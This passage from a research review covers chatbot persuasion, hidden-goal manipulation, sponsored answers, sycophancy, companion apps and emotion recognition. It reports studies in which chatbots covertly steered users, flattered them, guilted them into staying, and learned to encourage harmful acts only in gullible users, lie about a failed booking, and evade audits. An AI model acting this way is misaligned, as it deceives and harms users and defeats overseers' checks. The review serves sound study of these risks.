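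The studies also used different data. Matz and colleagues used psychological traits, while Hackenburg and colleagues used people's initial opinions, their reasons for them, and details such as age and party. The debate result compares a chatbot with people, so it reflects both the value of the data and any advantage the chatbot had without it. Bengio and colleagues report that personalisation produced a gain of about three points in some studies and little or none in others.

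The large British experiments are the best evidence on political conversations, and they suggest that a profile of the user adds little to a chatbot's persuasiveness. They are weaker evidence about advertising. All these researchers also collected participants' personal data through surveys. A chatbot that remembers months of private conversation has different and more intimate information, and these experiments did not test what it could do with that information.

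### A chatbot with instructions to manipulate

The fact that a chatbot persuaded someone does not show whether it did so by giving reasons or by bypassing the person's reasoning. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to distinguish the two in a study of Google's own Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India.

Each participant considered one subject. In the public policy experiments, this was a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In the finance experiments, participants divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they compared two invented supplements, one stronger and the other safer.

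A control group turned over flip cards with written arguments that favoured one side. A second group talked to a chatbot with a covert goal of promoting one side and instructions not to deceive or invent facts. A third group's chatbot also had a covert goal, but had explicit instructions to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and doubts about other sources. Afterwards, participants could donate part of their bonus payment to a campaign, invest it, or spend it on a trial of a supplement. They believed these choices were real, although the researchers had invented the campaigns, funds and supplements.

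The table shows the share of participants who did what the cards or chatbot promoted, or who committed money. The switching figures cover only people who began on the opposite side.

| Outcome | Flip cards | Chatbot with covert goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Switched preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Switched preferred supplement | 46% | 41% (not significant) | 55% |
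| Donated to a policy campaign | 12% | 15% (not significant) | 15% (not significant) |
| Invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Bought a supplement trial | 10% | 10% (not significant) | 11% (not significant) |

Finance was the only subject in which the chatbots clearly affected what people did with money. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a conversation may have helped participants engage with the technical details better than the cards did, in which case some of the effect was education. The experiment had no group that talked to a neutral chatbot, so it can't separate the effect of the covert goal from the effect of conversation itself.

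The health results were mixed. The chatbot with only a covert goal was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences (50% against 58%), while the one told to manipulate changed more minds than the cards. The health cards took the form of reviews from a focus group, which may have made them unusually convincing. Participants also found the health chatbot repetitive and less knowledgeable, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious about medical subjects.

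To measure manipulation, the researchers had a language model check the public policy conversations for eight manipulative cues. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the chatbot that had only a covert goal. Yet the two chatbots had statistically indistinguishable effects on policy opinions, petition signing and donations.

Conversations in which the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt tended to change people less, while those in which it attacked an out-group or cast doubt on other sources tended to change them more. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting. Still, a developer who counts manipulative phrases is measuring process harm, and the count does not consistently predict whether anyone will act on them.

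Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants mostly resembled each other. In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants were more likely to commit money or take a step such as signing a petition, though fewer of them strengthened their original view. A developer therefore can't test a model on Americans and assume the result holds in India. But the comparisons combine people who talked to a chatbot with people who read the cards, so they don't show that chatbots manipulate Indians more easily.

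### Hidden aims

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave chatbots hidden objectives in conversations about financial and emotional decisions, and participants shifted towards harmful options. Shen and colleagues report that a hidden objective alone worked nearly as well as one combined with explicit psychological strategies.

Shen and colleagues ran a related experiment, called PUPPET, in which 1,035 people in the US and UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations, the chatbot secretly promoted a harmful aim, such as getting the person to invest more even at high risk. In others, its hidden aim was to help the person, or it had no hidden aim. Participants rated a relevant belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

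The researchers then ran earlier tools for detecting manipulation on the transcripts. Scores for manipulative tactics did not correlate significantly with how far beliefs moved. Only a general rating of persuasiveness did, and the correlation was weak. Language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict the change directly, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 (where 1 would be perfect). But their predictions were typically off by 20 to 22 points, and guessing the average change every time would have been off by about 22. So an auditor can't yet tell from transcripts which users a chatbot has influenced.

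### Sponsored answers

The most obvious hidden aim for a chatbot is to sell something. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search engine or one of five leading chatbot models. They had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

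| Form of promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine placed sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot placed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

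The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were in fact promoted, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. When the chatbot was instructed to persuade and there was no label, fewer than one in four participants noticed any bias, though those who did could usually identify the promoted books. Hiding the promotion made it less effective, but participants still chose promoted books at nearly twice the rate they did with the search engine. The labels made no statistically significant difference to what participants chose.

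Participants did not seem to regret their choices much. When the researchers offered a dollar in place of the book, about a third kept the book, whether or not a chatbot had promoted it. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot. This suggests that the choices themselves did little harm, but the design made such harm unlikely because the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so these were on average as good as the others. A real sponsor may pay most to promote a product that would not sell on its merits.

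In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that many companies were beginning to place sponsored content in chatbot conversations or use AI sales agents on their websites. By April, according to Salvi and colleagues, major companies were experimenting with sponsored content in AI products, after earlier describing advertising in chats as "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". Salvi and colleagues also cite a figure of roughly 23% for the share of American consumers who made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025.

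In the book experiment, a chatbot that put sponsored books first but described them neutrally had little more influence than the search engine. An advertisement next to an honest answer is therefore a much smaller concern than a hidden, paid instruction that changes what the model writes.

### Do warnings protect people?

A warning more detailed than a "Sponsored" label worked much better in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, an experiment in which 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a subject they were unsure about. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. After the third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply named the kind of pressure it used. These participants could click to see the manipulative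 phrase highlighted, with an explanation of how it might be influencing them and which hidden aim it might serve.

Participants' beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without the warnings, but only 3.3 points with them. Participants who saw the warnings also trusted the chatbot's intentions less. Yet they offered no resistance in about 40% of their messages and challenged its motives in fewer than 5%. They were far more likely to dispute what it said.

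A company could not simply add this system to an existing chatbot, because the tags came from the chatbot's own plan, in which it recorded the tactic it was about to use. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, a language model's labels barely agreed with those of two human readers, who agreed only moderately with each other. All the chatbots tested were manipulative, so the experiment could not show whether false alarms would discourage people from taking honest advice. People who have just read a notice about manipulation may also report less change because they can guess what the researchers expect.

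Even so, a "Sponsored" label on a book identifies a product that someone has paid to promote, whereas the DISARM tags showed people, as they read, which words were meant to influence them and why. This may be what helped, but the experiment tested the notice, tags and explanations together, so it doesn't show which of them made the difference.

### From paid experiments to daily life

All of these experiments gave the chatbot a willing audience. Participants in the 2025 political experiments had to complete only two exchanges but averaged seven, which suggests that many were interested. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt whether people will continue demanding political discussions outside a survey. A campaign would first have to get voters to open the chat, and Bengio and colleagues point out that reaching people often costs more than producing the content. Voters would also hear from the other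 side, unlike the participants, who heard from only one persuader.

A month after talking to GPT-4o about politics, participants retained 36–42% of the immediate change in their opinions. The PUPPET and DISARM researchers measured beliefs only right after a single conversation. Slider ratings also capture only what people report, which may differ from what they will do. In the finance experiment, the chatbots changed both what people reported and what they did, but in the policy experiment they changed opinions without significantly changing donations.

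Ethical rules also keep the stakes low. Researchers can't put anyone's savings at risk, so they can't find out whether people would guard them more carefully than an imaginary $1,000 or be easier to frighten. And a ten-minute chat with a stranger can't reproduce the trust that builds up over months with a companion chatbot (one used for an ongoing friendly or romantic relationship).

There is still little evidence from outside the laboratory. AI companies investigating covert influence campaigns have found little sign that people widely shared the AI-generated content. These findings are reassuring about propaganda posts, but less so about private conversations, which leave no public trace.

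### Facts, false facts and hidden sponsors

If chatbots persuade mainly by giving people facts, much of their influence looks like rational persuasion. Someone who changes their mind about a railway after learning true, relevant facts about it has made no mistake, however large the change. Appeals to fear and guilt are the clearest manipulation in these experiments, but they do not appear to be the most persuasive tactic.

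Rational persuasion requires that a person can examine what they hear, which is difficult when a chatbot presents many facts quickly. When instructed to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. In a nine-minute conversation, that leaves about 20 seconds for each claim, including the time to read and reply. People will take most of the claims on trust, as they do with doctors and newspapers, and this is reasonable if the source is reliable. But the instruction that made chatbots most persuasive also made them less accurate, so that trust was less justified.

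Chatbot persuasion is harder to defend when it relies on false claims. The user may reason well and still reach a bad conclusion because the chatbot supplied a false premise. This is deception if the company intends it, but more often nobody will have chosen the falsehood. Even so, a company that knows an instruction cuts its chatbot's accuracy from 78% to 62%, and keeps the instruction because it makes the chatbot more persuasive, is at least careless in the way Klenk's account of manipulation describes.

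A hidden sponsor can make even true statements manipulative. Suppose a chatbot recommends a sponsored laptop, describes its strengths accurately and leaves out a better one whose maker has not paid. The customer could check every sentence and find nothing wrong. But they don't know about the sponsorship, which would lead them to look elsewhere, and they have no reason to ask about it because the chatbot seems impartial.

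In the book experiment, the average detection score was only 35% even with a warning and a label on every sponsored book. In principle, customers who know about the payment can allow for it, but Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants may not have connected the labels with bias in the chatbot's advice. Some participants may instead have seen the labels, judged the books on their merits and not minded who was paying.

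## Why do chatbots flatter and attract attachment, and whom does it harm?

Companies train chatbots partly on what people like to hear, so a chatbot can steer people even without a sponsor or a hidden aim. This training encourages sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The same training may also help explain why some users become attached to chatbots.

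### How approval turns into flattery

To turn a language model into a chatbot, a company shows people two answers to the same question and asks which is better. A second program, the preference model, learns from many such choices to give each answer a score. The gap between two scores gives the predicted choice:

probability that people prefer B to A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of B − score of A))

The company then tunes the chatbot to give answers that score well.

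Suppose a user asks whether a café's business plan is sound, and the plan leaves out the rent. Answer A points this out and calculates that the café would lose money. Answer B praises the plan and suggests a name for the café. Of 100 people who compare the answers, 40 choose A and 60 choose B, because B is friendlier and they haven't checked the sums. To match this split, the preference model has to score B about 0.4 higher than A.

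Tuning can turn that narrow majority into a near certainty. A standard method rewards high scores but penalises the chatbot for departing from its earlier behaviour, and the company chooses a number, β, for the strength of the penalty. The best trade-off is:

odds of B after tuning = odds of B before tuning × e^(score gap ÷ β)

If the chatbot used to give the two answers equally often and β is 0.1, the odds of B rise to about 58 to 1. The chatbot now praises the plan 98% of the time, although four in ten people preferred the warning. If 60 of the 100 people had checked the sums and chosen A, the same method would have made the chatbot mention the rent almost every time.

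Companies train chatbots on several signals, and the balance between them affects how much the chatbots flatter users. In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, four days after starting to release it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

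Some of OpenAI's expert testers had warned that the model "felt" slightly off. But users in a small test liked it, and OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, so the company launched it. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

### Flattering only the users who reward it

The GPT-4o update was sycophantic enough for users and staff to notice within days. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how training could produce behaviour that is harder to notice. They trained small, freely available models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by drugs, violence or theft. When all the users rewarded encouragement to act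 on these temptations, the chatbot learned within a few rounds of training to provide it.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users respond this way, and gave these users backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, it scored about the same as before training. An auditor who read 100 random conversations would expect to find only about two with vulnerable users.

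Attempts to prevent the behaviour worked only partly. In another setting, a chatbot whose booking tool failed learned to tell users that it had made the booking. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking, which still avoided the bad rating that came with admitting the error.

No real people took part, and the researchers chose which users would reward bad advice. The experiment shows that the incentive can produce this behaviour, as does Carroll's simulation, in which a recommender shifted users' tastes to increase engagement. The experiment does not show that any chatbot on the market behaves this way.

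### Advice that takes the user's side

There is better evidence that real chatbots side with users too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models on requests for personal advice and descriptions of harmful acts. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

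The models included OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the tests ended in August 2025. AI companies have since released newer models, so these figures may not describe the chatbots people use now.

The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a critical chatbot. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the flattering one rated themselves about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Other participants imagined themselves in a dispute, read a flattering or critical reply about it, and wrote to the other person. Half of those who read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who read a critical one. The effect on their judgement was about the same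 whether they thought the reply came from a person or an AI.

In the live conversations, people trusted the flattering chatbot 8–9% more than the critical one and were 13% more willing to use it again. People who mistake flattery for an impartial opinion have no reason to discount it, and Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title reports that participants described the two chatbots as objective or fair about equally often.

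The study's main weakness is that it compared a chatbot instructed to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable with one instructed to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people feel guiltier than they should. The researchers left out a neutral chatbot because people often read neutral replies as approval. The study also deliberately used ambiguous real conflicts, so nobody could say which participants should have apologised. The imagined disputes are better evidence of bad judgement, since participants imagined being someone whom Reddit readers had found at fault.

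*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) covers five studies with 3,075 people. In one, people talked to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks, while a control group used none. The paper reports that sycophantic AI makes dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding over time. People who get used to constant agreement may find it harder to deal with a friend who sometimes disagrees.

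### What companions say when users leave

Companion apps have a more direct reason to keep people using them, since many earn money from subscriptions, advertising or in-app purchases. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, audited six popular apps by having GPT-4o play the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, the simulated user said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers recorded the app's reply.

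In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used at least one manipulative tactic, such as guilt, pressure to answer or a hint that the user would miss something. The share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, with Character.ai at 26.5% and Replika at 31%. The sixth app, Flourish, a mental wellness app, used none, so a companion app can evidently let users leave without manipulating them. The audit does not show whether anyone designed these replies or whether they resulted from the models' training.

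To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied neutrally or with one of five tactics, and participants could leave or stay. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Would stop using the app |
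|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Says there is one more thing to tell | 3.6 | 98 | 43 (not significant) |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 1.0 | 43 | 48 (not significant) |
| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

Every tactic made people stay longer, but not because they were enjoying themselves. Curiosity explained why the "one more thing" message worked, and anger explained some of the extra messages people sent after every tactic. Guilt explained none of them, even when the chatbot's message was a plea. Many people also stayed to be polite. The researchers read a sample of the conversations that continued, and in about three-quarters of them the person said again that they were leaving. A company that measures engagement by counting messages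 would include these attempts to leave.

The "one more thing" message kept people longest and did not make them want to quit the app, so a company that uses it risks little customer backlash. The extra time was under two minutes, though, and participants had only just started using the companion. Guilt might work better on someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year, which the experiment could not test.

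### Growing attached while enjoying it less

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford varied how much a chatbot sought a relationship with its users. They found a pattern in a model's internal activity that goes with warmth, humour, claims of feeling and interest in the user, and added or subtracted it to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very intimate. They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of the versions for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

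At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 0–100 scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had narrowed to four points. Yet users of the relationship-seeking versions were about six points sadder when conversations ended, and they became more interested in having an AI companion in future. They also felt less and less understood over the month. The researchers compare this to habits that people still want after they have come to enjoy them less.

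A fairly warm chatbot attracted more attachment than a very intimate one, which seems to have put people off. On the researchers' scale of warmth from −1 to +1, attachment peaked at about 0.5, and the typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.3. Among the 100 models from 2023 to 2025 that they tested, newer ones sought relationships more. Companies that tune chatbots on first impressions will overestimate how much people enjoy this warmth after a month.

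For 23% of participants, sadness at parting from the chatbot grew over the month while their liking for it fell, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. Some of these people used relationship-avoiding versions, but the pattern was more common with relationship-seeking ones, affecting about one additional person for every 23 users. When the conversations were also about emotional subjects, it affected one additional person for every 11. These are trends in people's ratings, not diagnoses of addiction.

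The relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on mental health or loneliness over the month of conversation. People who discussed emotional subjects ended the month in worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, but the difference was very small (0.06 standard deviations).

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran another four-week trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation. People who used the chatbot longer each day ended up lonelier, spent less time with other people and depended on it more emotionally, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels on these measures.

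Participants chose how long to talk, so this result doesn't establish that heavy use makes people lonely, although people often cite it as evidence that it does. Someone whose relationship broke up in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and therefore talked to the chatbot more.

The randomised comparisons are more reliable, and they did not show that more human-like chatbots are worse. At average levels of use, both voices left people slightly less lonely and less dependent than text did. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than open-ended conversations did. Overall, participants became a little less lonely and socialised a little less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT.

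### Do chatbots relieve loneliness?

People often feel better after talking to a companion. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that companions reduced loneliness, mainly because users felt heard. Kirk and colleagues found that the warmer versions improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this benefit faded over the month. Some of the 18 users in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* also used a chatbot to practise difficult conversations before having them with, for example, a supervisor.

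Some studies have found relief from loneliness that lasted for months. Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, describes research on severely lonely students in China who used Replika and were less lonely after one, three and five months. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of 291 older people living alone, in which those who often used an AI smart speaker were less lonely two months later. But participants chose how often to use the speaker, and those already recovering from a bad period may have used it more. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three randomised trials with 190 older people, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule out either a large benefit or a large harm.

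Randomised trials published in 2026 have been less encouraging. beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* summarises one by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues, in which 296 new university students spent two weeks texting a supportive chatbot, texting a random fellow student or writing a short journal. PsyPost reports that loneliness fell among those who texted a fellow student, who also felt less isolated than the journal writers. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion, which counts against the idea that companions are inherently addictive.

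The largest experiment, which followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks, found that people may feel better about a conversation with a chatbot and still end up lonelier (reported in Osmonbekov, 2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*).

These results are easier to reconcile if a chatbot's effect depends on what it replaces. A conversation with one may help someone who would otherwise have spent the evening alone, but leave someone who would have phoned a sister worse off. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) offers some evidence for this idea. It reports that people at first preferred humans for emotional support, but that a month of routine conversation with a general-purpose chatbot shifted their preferences towards AI. Nobody had asked them to seek emotional support from it.

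Two other long-term studies point to possible harm, though neither assigned anyone to use a chatbot. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because those users spent less time with people. The researchers adjusted for the 63% who did not return, but the adjustment depends on assumptions about why they left. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness* describes surveys four months apart, in which emotional isolation predicted more use of chatbots for company, and more use then predicted further isolation. If both effects are real, isolation and chatbot use could reinforce each other.

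It is not yet clear who benefits. The Chinese study suggests that very lonely people can, but Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social contacts who turn to companions for emotional support. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* finds stronger evidence of benefit for chatbots that deliver structured therapy. The review also concludes that researchers have documented dependence and social withdrawal in some groups of users, but have not measured how often chatbots cause them in the population.

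### Delusion, self-harm and suicide

Average effects on loneliness are a poor guide to the worst cases. News reports and lawsuits have linked chatbots to delusions, self-harm and the deaths of young users. Sycophancy is a plausible cause, because a person who is developing a delusion needs someone to question it. When Cheng and colleagues gave the 11 models statements describing harmful or irresponsible acts, the models endorsed the act in 47% of the cases where they took a clear position. De Freitas and colleagues cite research finding that companion apps often responded badly to users who disclosed a mental health crisis.

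A case report with a full transcript can show what the chatbot wrote, for instance whether it confirmed a delusion, described a method of suicide or discouraged the user from telling their family, and whether the user or the chatbot raised the idea first. This may be enough to show that the chatbot was unsafe. But the transcript cannot show whether the person would have become ill or died without the chatbot, particularly as people in distress are more likely to turn to one.

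Case reports can't show how common such harm is either. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a first psychotic episode each year for reasons unrelated to AI. Among 500 million chatbot users, that would be 50,000 people a year, many with long, strange chatbot conversations on their phones. Journalists and lawyers also hear mostly about cases that ended badly. People whom a chatbot persuaded to seek help have no reason to sue, and Fang and colleagues cite research suggesting that chatbots can help prevent suicide.

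However, the trials could find no harm on average and still miss severe harm to a small share of users. If a month of use caused a crisis in one user in 10,000, Kirk and colleagues would have expected only 0.2 cases among their 2,028 participants, whom they also monitored for signs of distress. The same rate among 500 million users would mean 50,000 crises.

AI companies are best placed to measure this. OpenAI already tests new models on small groups of users and compares their ratings and usage. If it gave a more sycophantic version to a million people and a less sycophantic one to another million, then compared signs of crisis in their conversations, it could probably detect an effect of one in 10,000. The experiment would need strong safeguards to be ethical.

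## Can AI tell what people feel, and how is that used?

To compare signs of crisis across a million conversations, an AI company would need software that recognises them. Recognising such signs is a form of emotion inference, which means estimating a person's emotional state from their face, voice, body signals, text or behaviour.

### From a signal to a label

An emotion recognition system records a signal with a camera, microphone, wristband or keyboard, and software turns it into features such as eyebrow height, vocal pitch, heart rate, pauses between keystrokes or word choice. Human raters label thousands of examples with the emotion they think they see or hear, and a model learns which features go with which labels. It can then give a new recording a category, such as "angry", or a score. With a general-purpose language model, a user can upload a picture and ask what the person in it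 feels, but the model has still learned largely from what people write about how others seem to feel.

*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system. The network takes up to a second of video of a face, at six frames per second, and turns each frame into 1,024 numbers. It then predicts what proportion of raters would choose each of 30 labels. It was trained on 342,546 ratings that English speakers in India gave to YouTube clips.

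Suppose a woman in one clip is frowning at a spreadsheet because she is concentrating, and seven out of ten raters label her angry. If the network outputs 0.7 for anger, it has predicted the raters' labels perfectly. More training data of the same kind would improve its predictions of raters' labels, but it still wouldn't enable the network to detect that she is calm.

In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) took models trained on observers' labels of emotion and tested them on people who had talked for about two minutes and then rated their own feelings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, a voice model's estimates of how calm or excited people were scored 0.48 against observers' ratings but only 0.03 against the speakers' own. Most models did better at estimating how positive or negative people felt, with scores of about 0.3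 against the speakers' ratings.

That score rose to 0.8 for one language model when people talked about the things that mattered most to them. If this result holds up, AI detects feelings most accurately in the kind of conversation people have with companion chatbots. But the same model also rated how personal each speech was, and it may have given high ratings to people who said outright how they felt.

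Emotions are also hard to read from written posts. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues asked 123 Americans to label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts. Averaged across emotions, five language models from 2024 found half of the emotions the writers reported, and 38% of the emotions the models named were correct. Human strangers found 24–29% and were right about as often as the models. Strangers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race did slightly better than others, so the choice of people who label its training data can affect whose feelings a system learns to recognise.

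### Do faces show emotions?

The idea that software can read emotions from faces draws on an older theory that a few basic emotions have universal expressions. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a 2026 review, describes the classic evidence for this theory. Researchers asked people in Papua New Guinea to show how they would look if, for example, their child had died, and Americans identified the emotions very accurately.

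*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed research on whether people reliably make the expected face when they feel anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or surprise, and whether each face is specific to its emotion. People made the expected faces more often than chance would predict, but not often enough for anyone to diagnose an emotion from a face. Barrett told The Times, in *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019), that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. They also scowl when confused or concentrating.

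The review attributes much of the apparent agreement between cultures to the way researchers asked the question. People who have to choose from a short list of emotions often pick the expected one, but they agree much less when they can use their own words. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea consistently saw a threat to attack in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners associate with fear. Even professional actors portrayed only three of 13 emotions (fear, happiness and surprise) with moderate consistency in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, which analysed photographs of them responding to detailed scenarios.

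In *Mapping the Passions*, a reply published alongside the review, other emotion researchers argue that matching six emotions to six faces was always too crude a test. They hold that expressions carry meaning even though they don't match emotions one to one, and that researchers should also measure the voice, the body and head movements, according to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*.

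Cowen, who co-wrote the reply, later provided the best evidence for it. Cowen's team collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching short videos, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan. Averaged across viewers, facial expressions were a very good predictor of the average feeling a video produced, with correlations of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. A single person's expressions were a poor predictor, with correlations of 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. The researchers had told participants to use their faces expressively, which people at work or on a train don't usually do. Cowen works for Hume AI, which sells emotion-related software.

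Averaging helps because individual quirks cancel out. In the American data, one person's face captured 14.5% of the useful variation in expression. For N people, the share is:

share captured = 0.145N ÷ (0.145N + 0.855)

The figure rises to 77% with 20 viewers and 94% with 100. A film studio that records 100 people watching a trailer can therefore learn a lot about how audiences will respond to it, but an employer who uses the same software on one worker learns very little about that worker. Barrett's review and the reply to it are compatible on this point, because the review concerns what a face reveals about one person at one moment.

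### How accurate are current models?

In *Face Is Not All You Need*, Jia, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested seven general-purpose models on video clips from films, vlogs and other sources. The models had to choose among seven emotions, so random guessing would be right about 14% of the time. With full picture and sound, the models were right 23–51% of the time. Several were small, cheap versions, so the strongest models available today may do better.

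AI models' scores for recognising emotion depend heavily on the test. *AffectVerse* (2026) presents a specialised model that averages 77% across nine standard datasets, but on some of these it only has to classify a speaker as sounding positive or negative. In *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), four of 20 models exceeded 60% on still photographs of faces. Most recognised happiness more than 80% of the time and almost never recognised contempt. These tests compare the models' answers with labels chosen by observers, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model had identified what the people in the pictures felt.

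Accuracy also differs between groups. In *ERM-MinMaxGAP*, Pang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested voice models on acted dialogue in three languages. The table shows the results for two of the models when given only the speech. The gap is the difference in accuracy between female and male speakers, in percentage points.

| Language | GPT-4o mini: accuracy | GPT-4o mini: gap | Kimi-Audio: accuracy | Kimi-Audio: gap |
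|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49% | 5.9 | 55% | 5.6 |
| German | 45% | 3.0 | 38% | 2.1 |
| Japanese | 40% | 2.1 | 27% | 1.5 |

Better accuracy did not always make the models fairer. When GPT-4o mini also received a transcript, its overall accuracy rose from 45% to 52%, but the gap between women and men grew from 4.0 to 5.3 points. A call centre that used Kimi-Audio to score customers' moods in English and Japanese could not fairly compare the scores across the two languages.

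### Why most alarms can be false

Even a far more accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms if the condition it detects is rare. For example, a hypothetical detector of acute distress might flag 90% of people who are in distress and wrongly flag 5% of those who are not. The table shows what would happen if a general messaging app and a crisis line each used it on 100,000 people.

| | Messaging app | Crisis line |
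|---|---|---|
| People in acute distress | 100 | 20,000 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 18,000 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | 4,000 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 98% | 18% |

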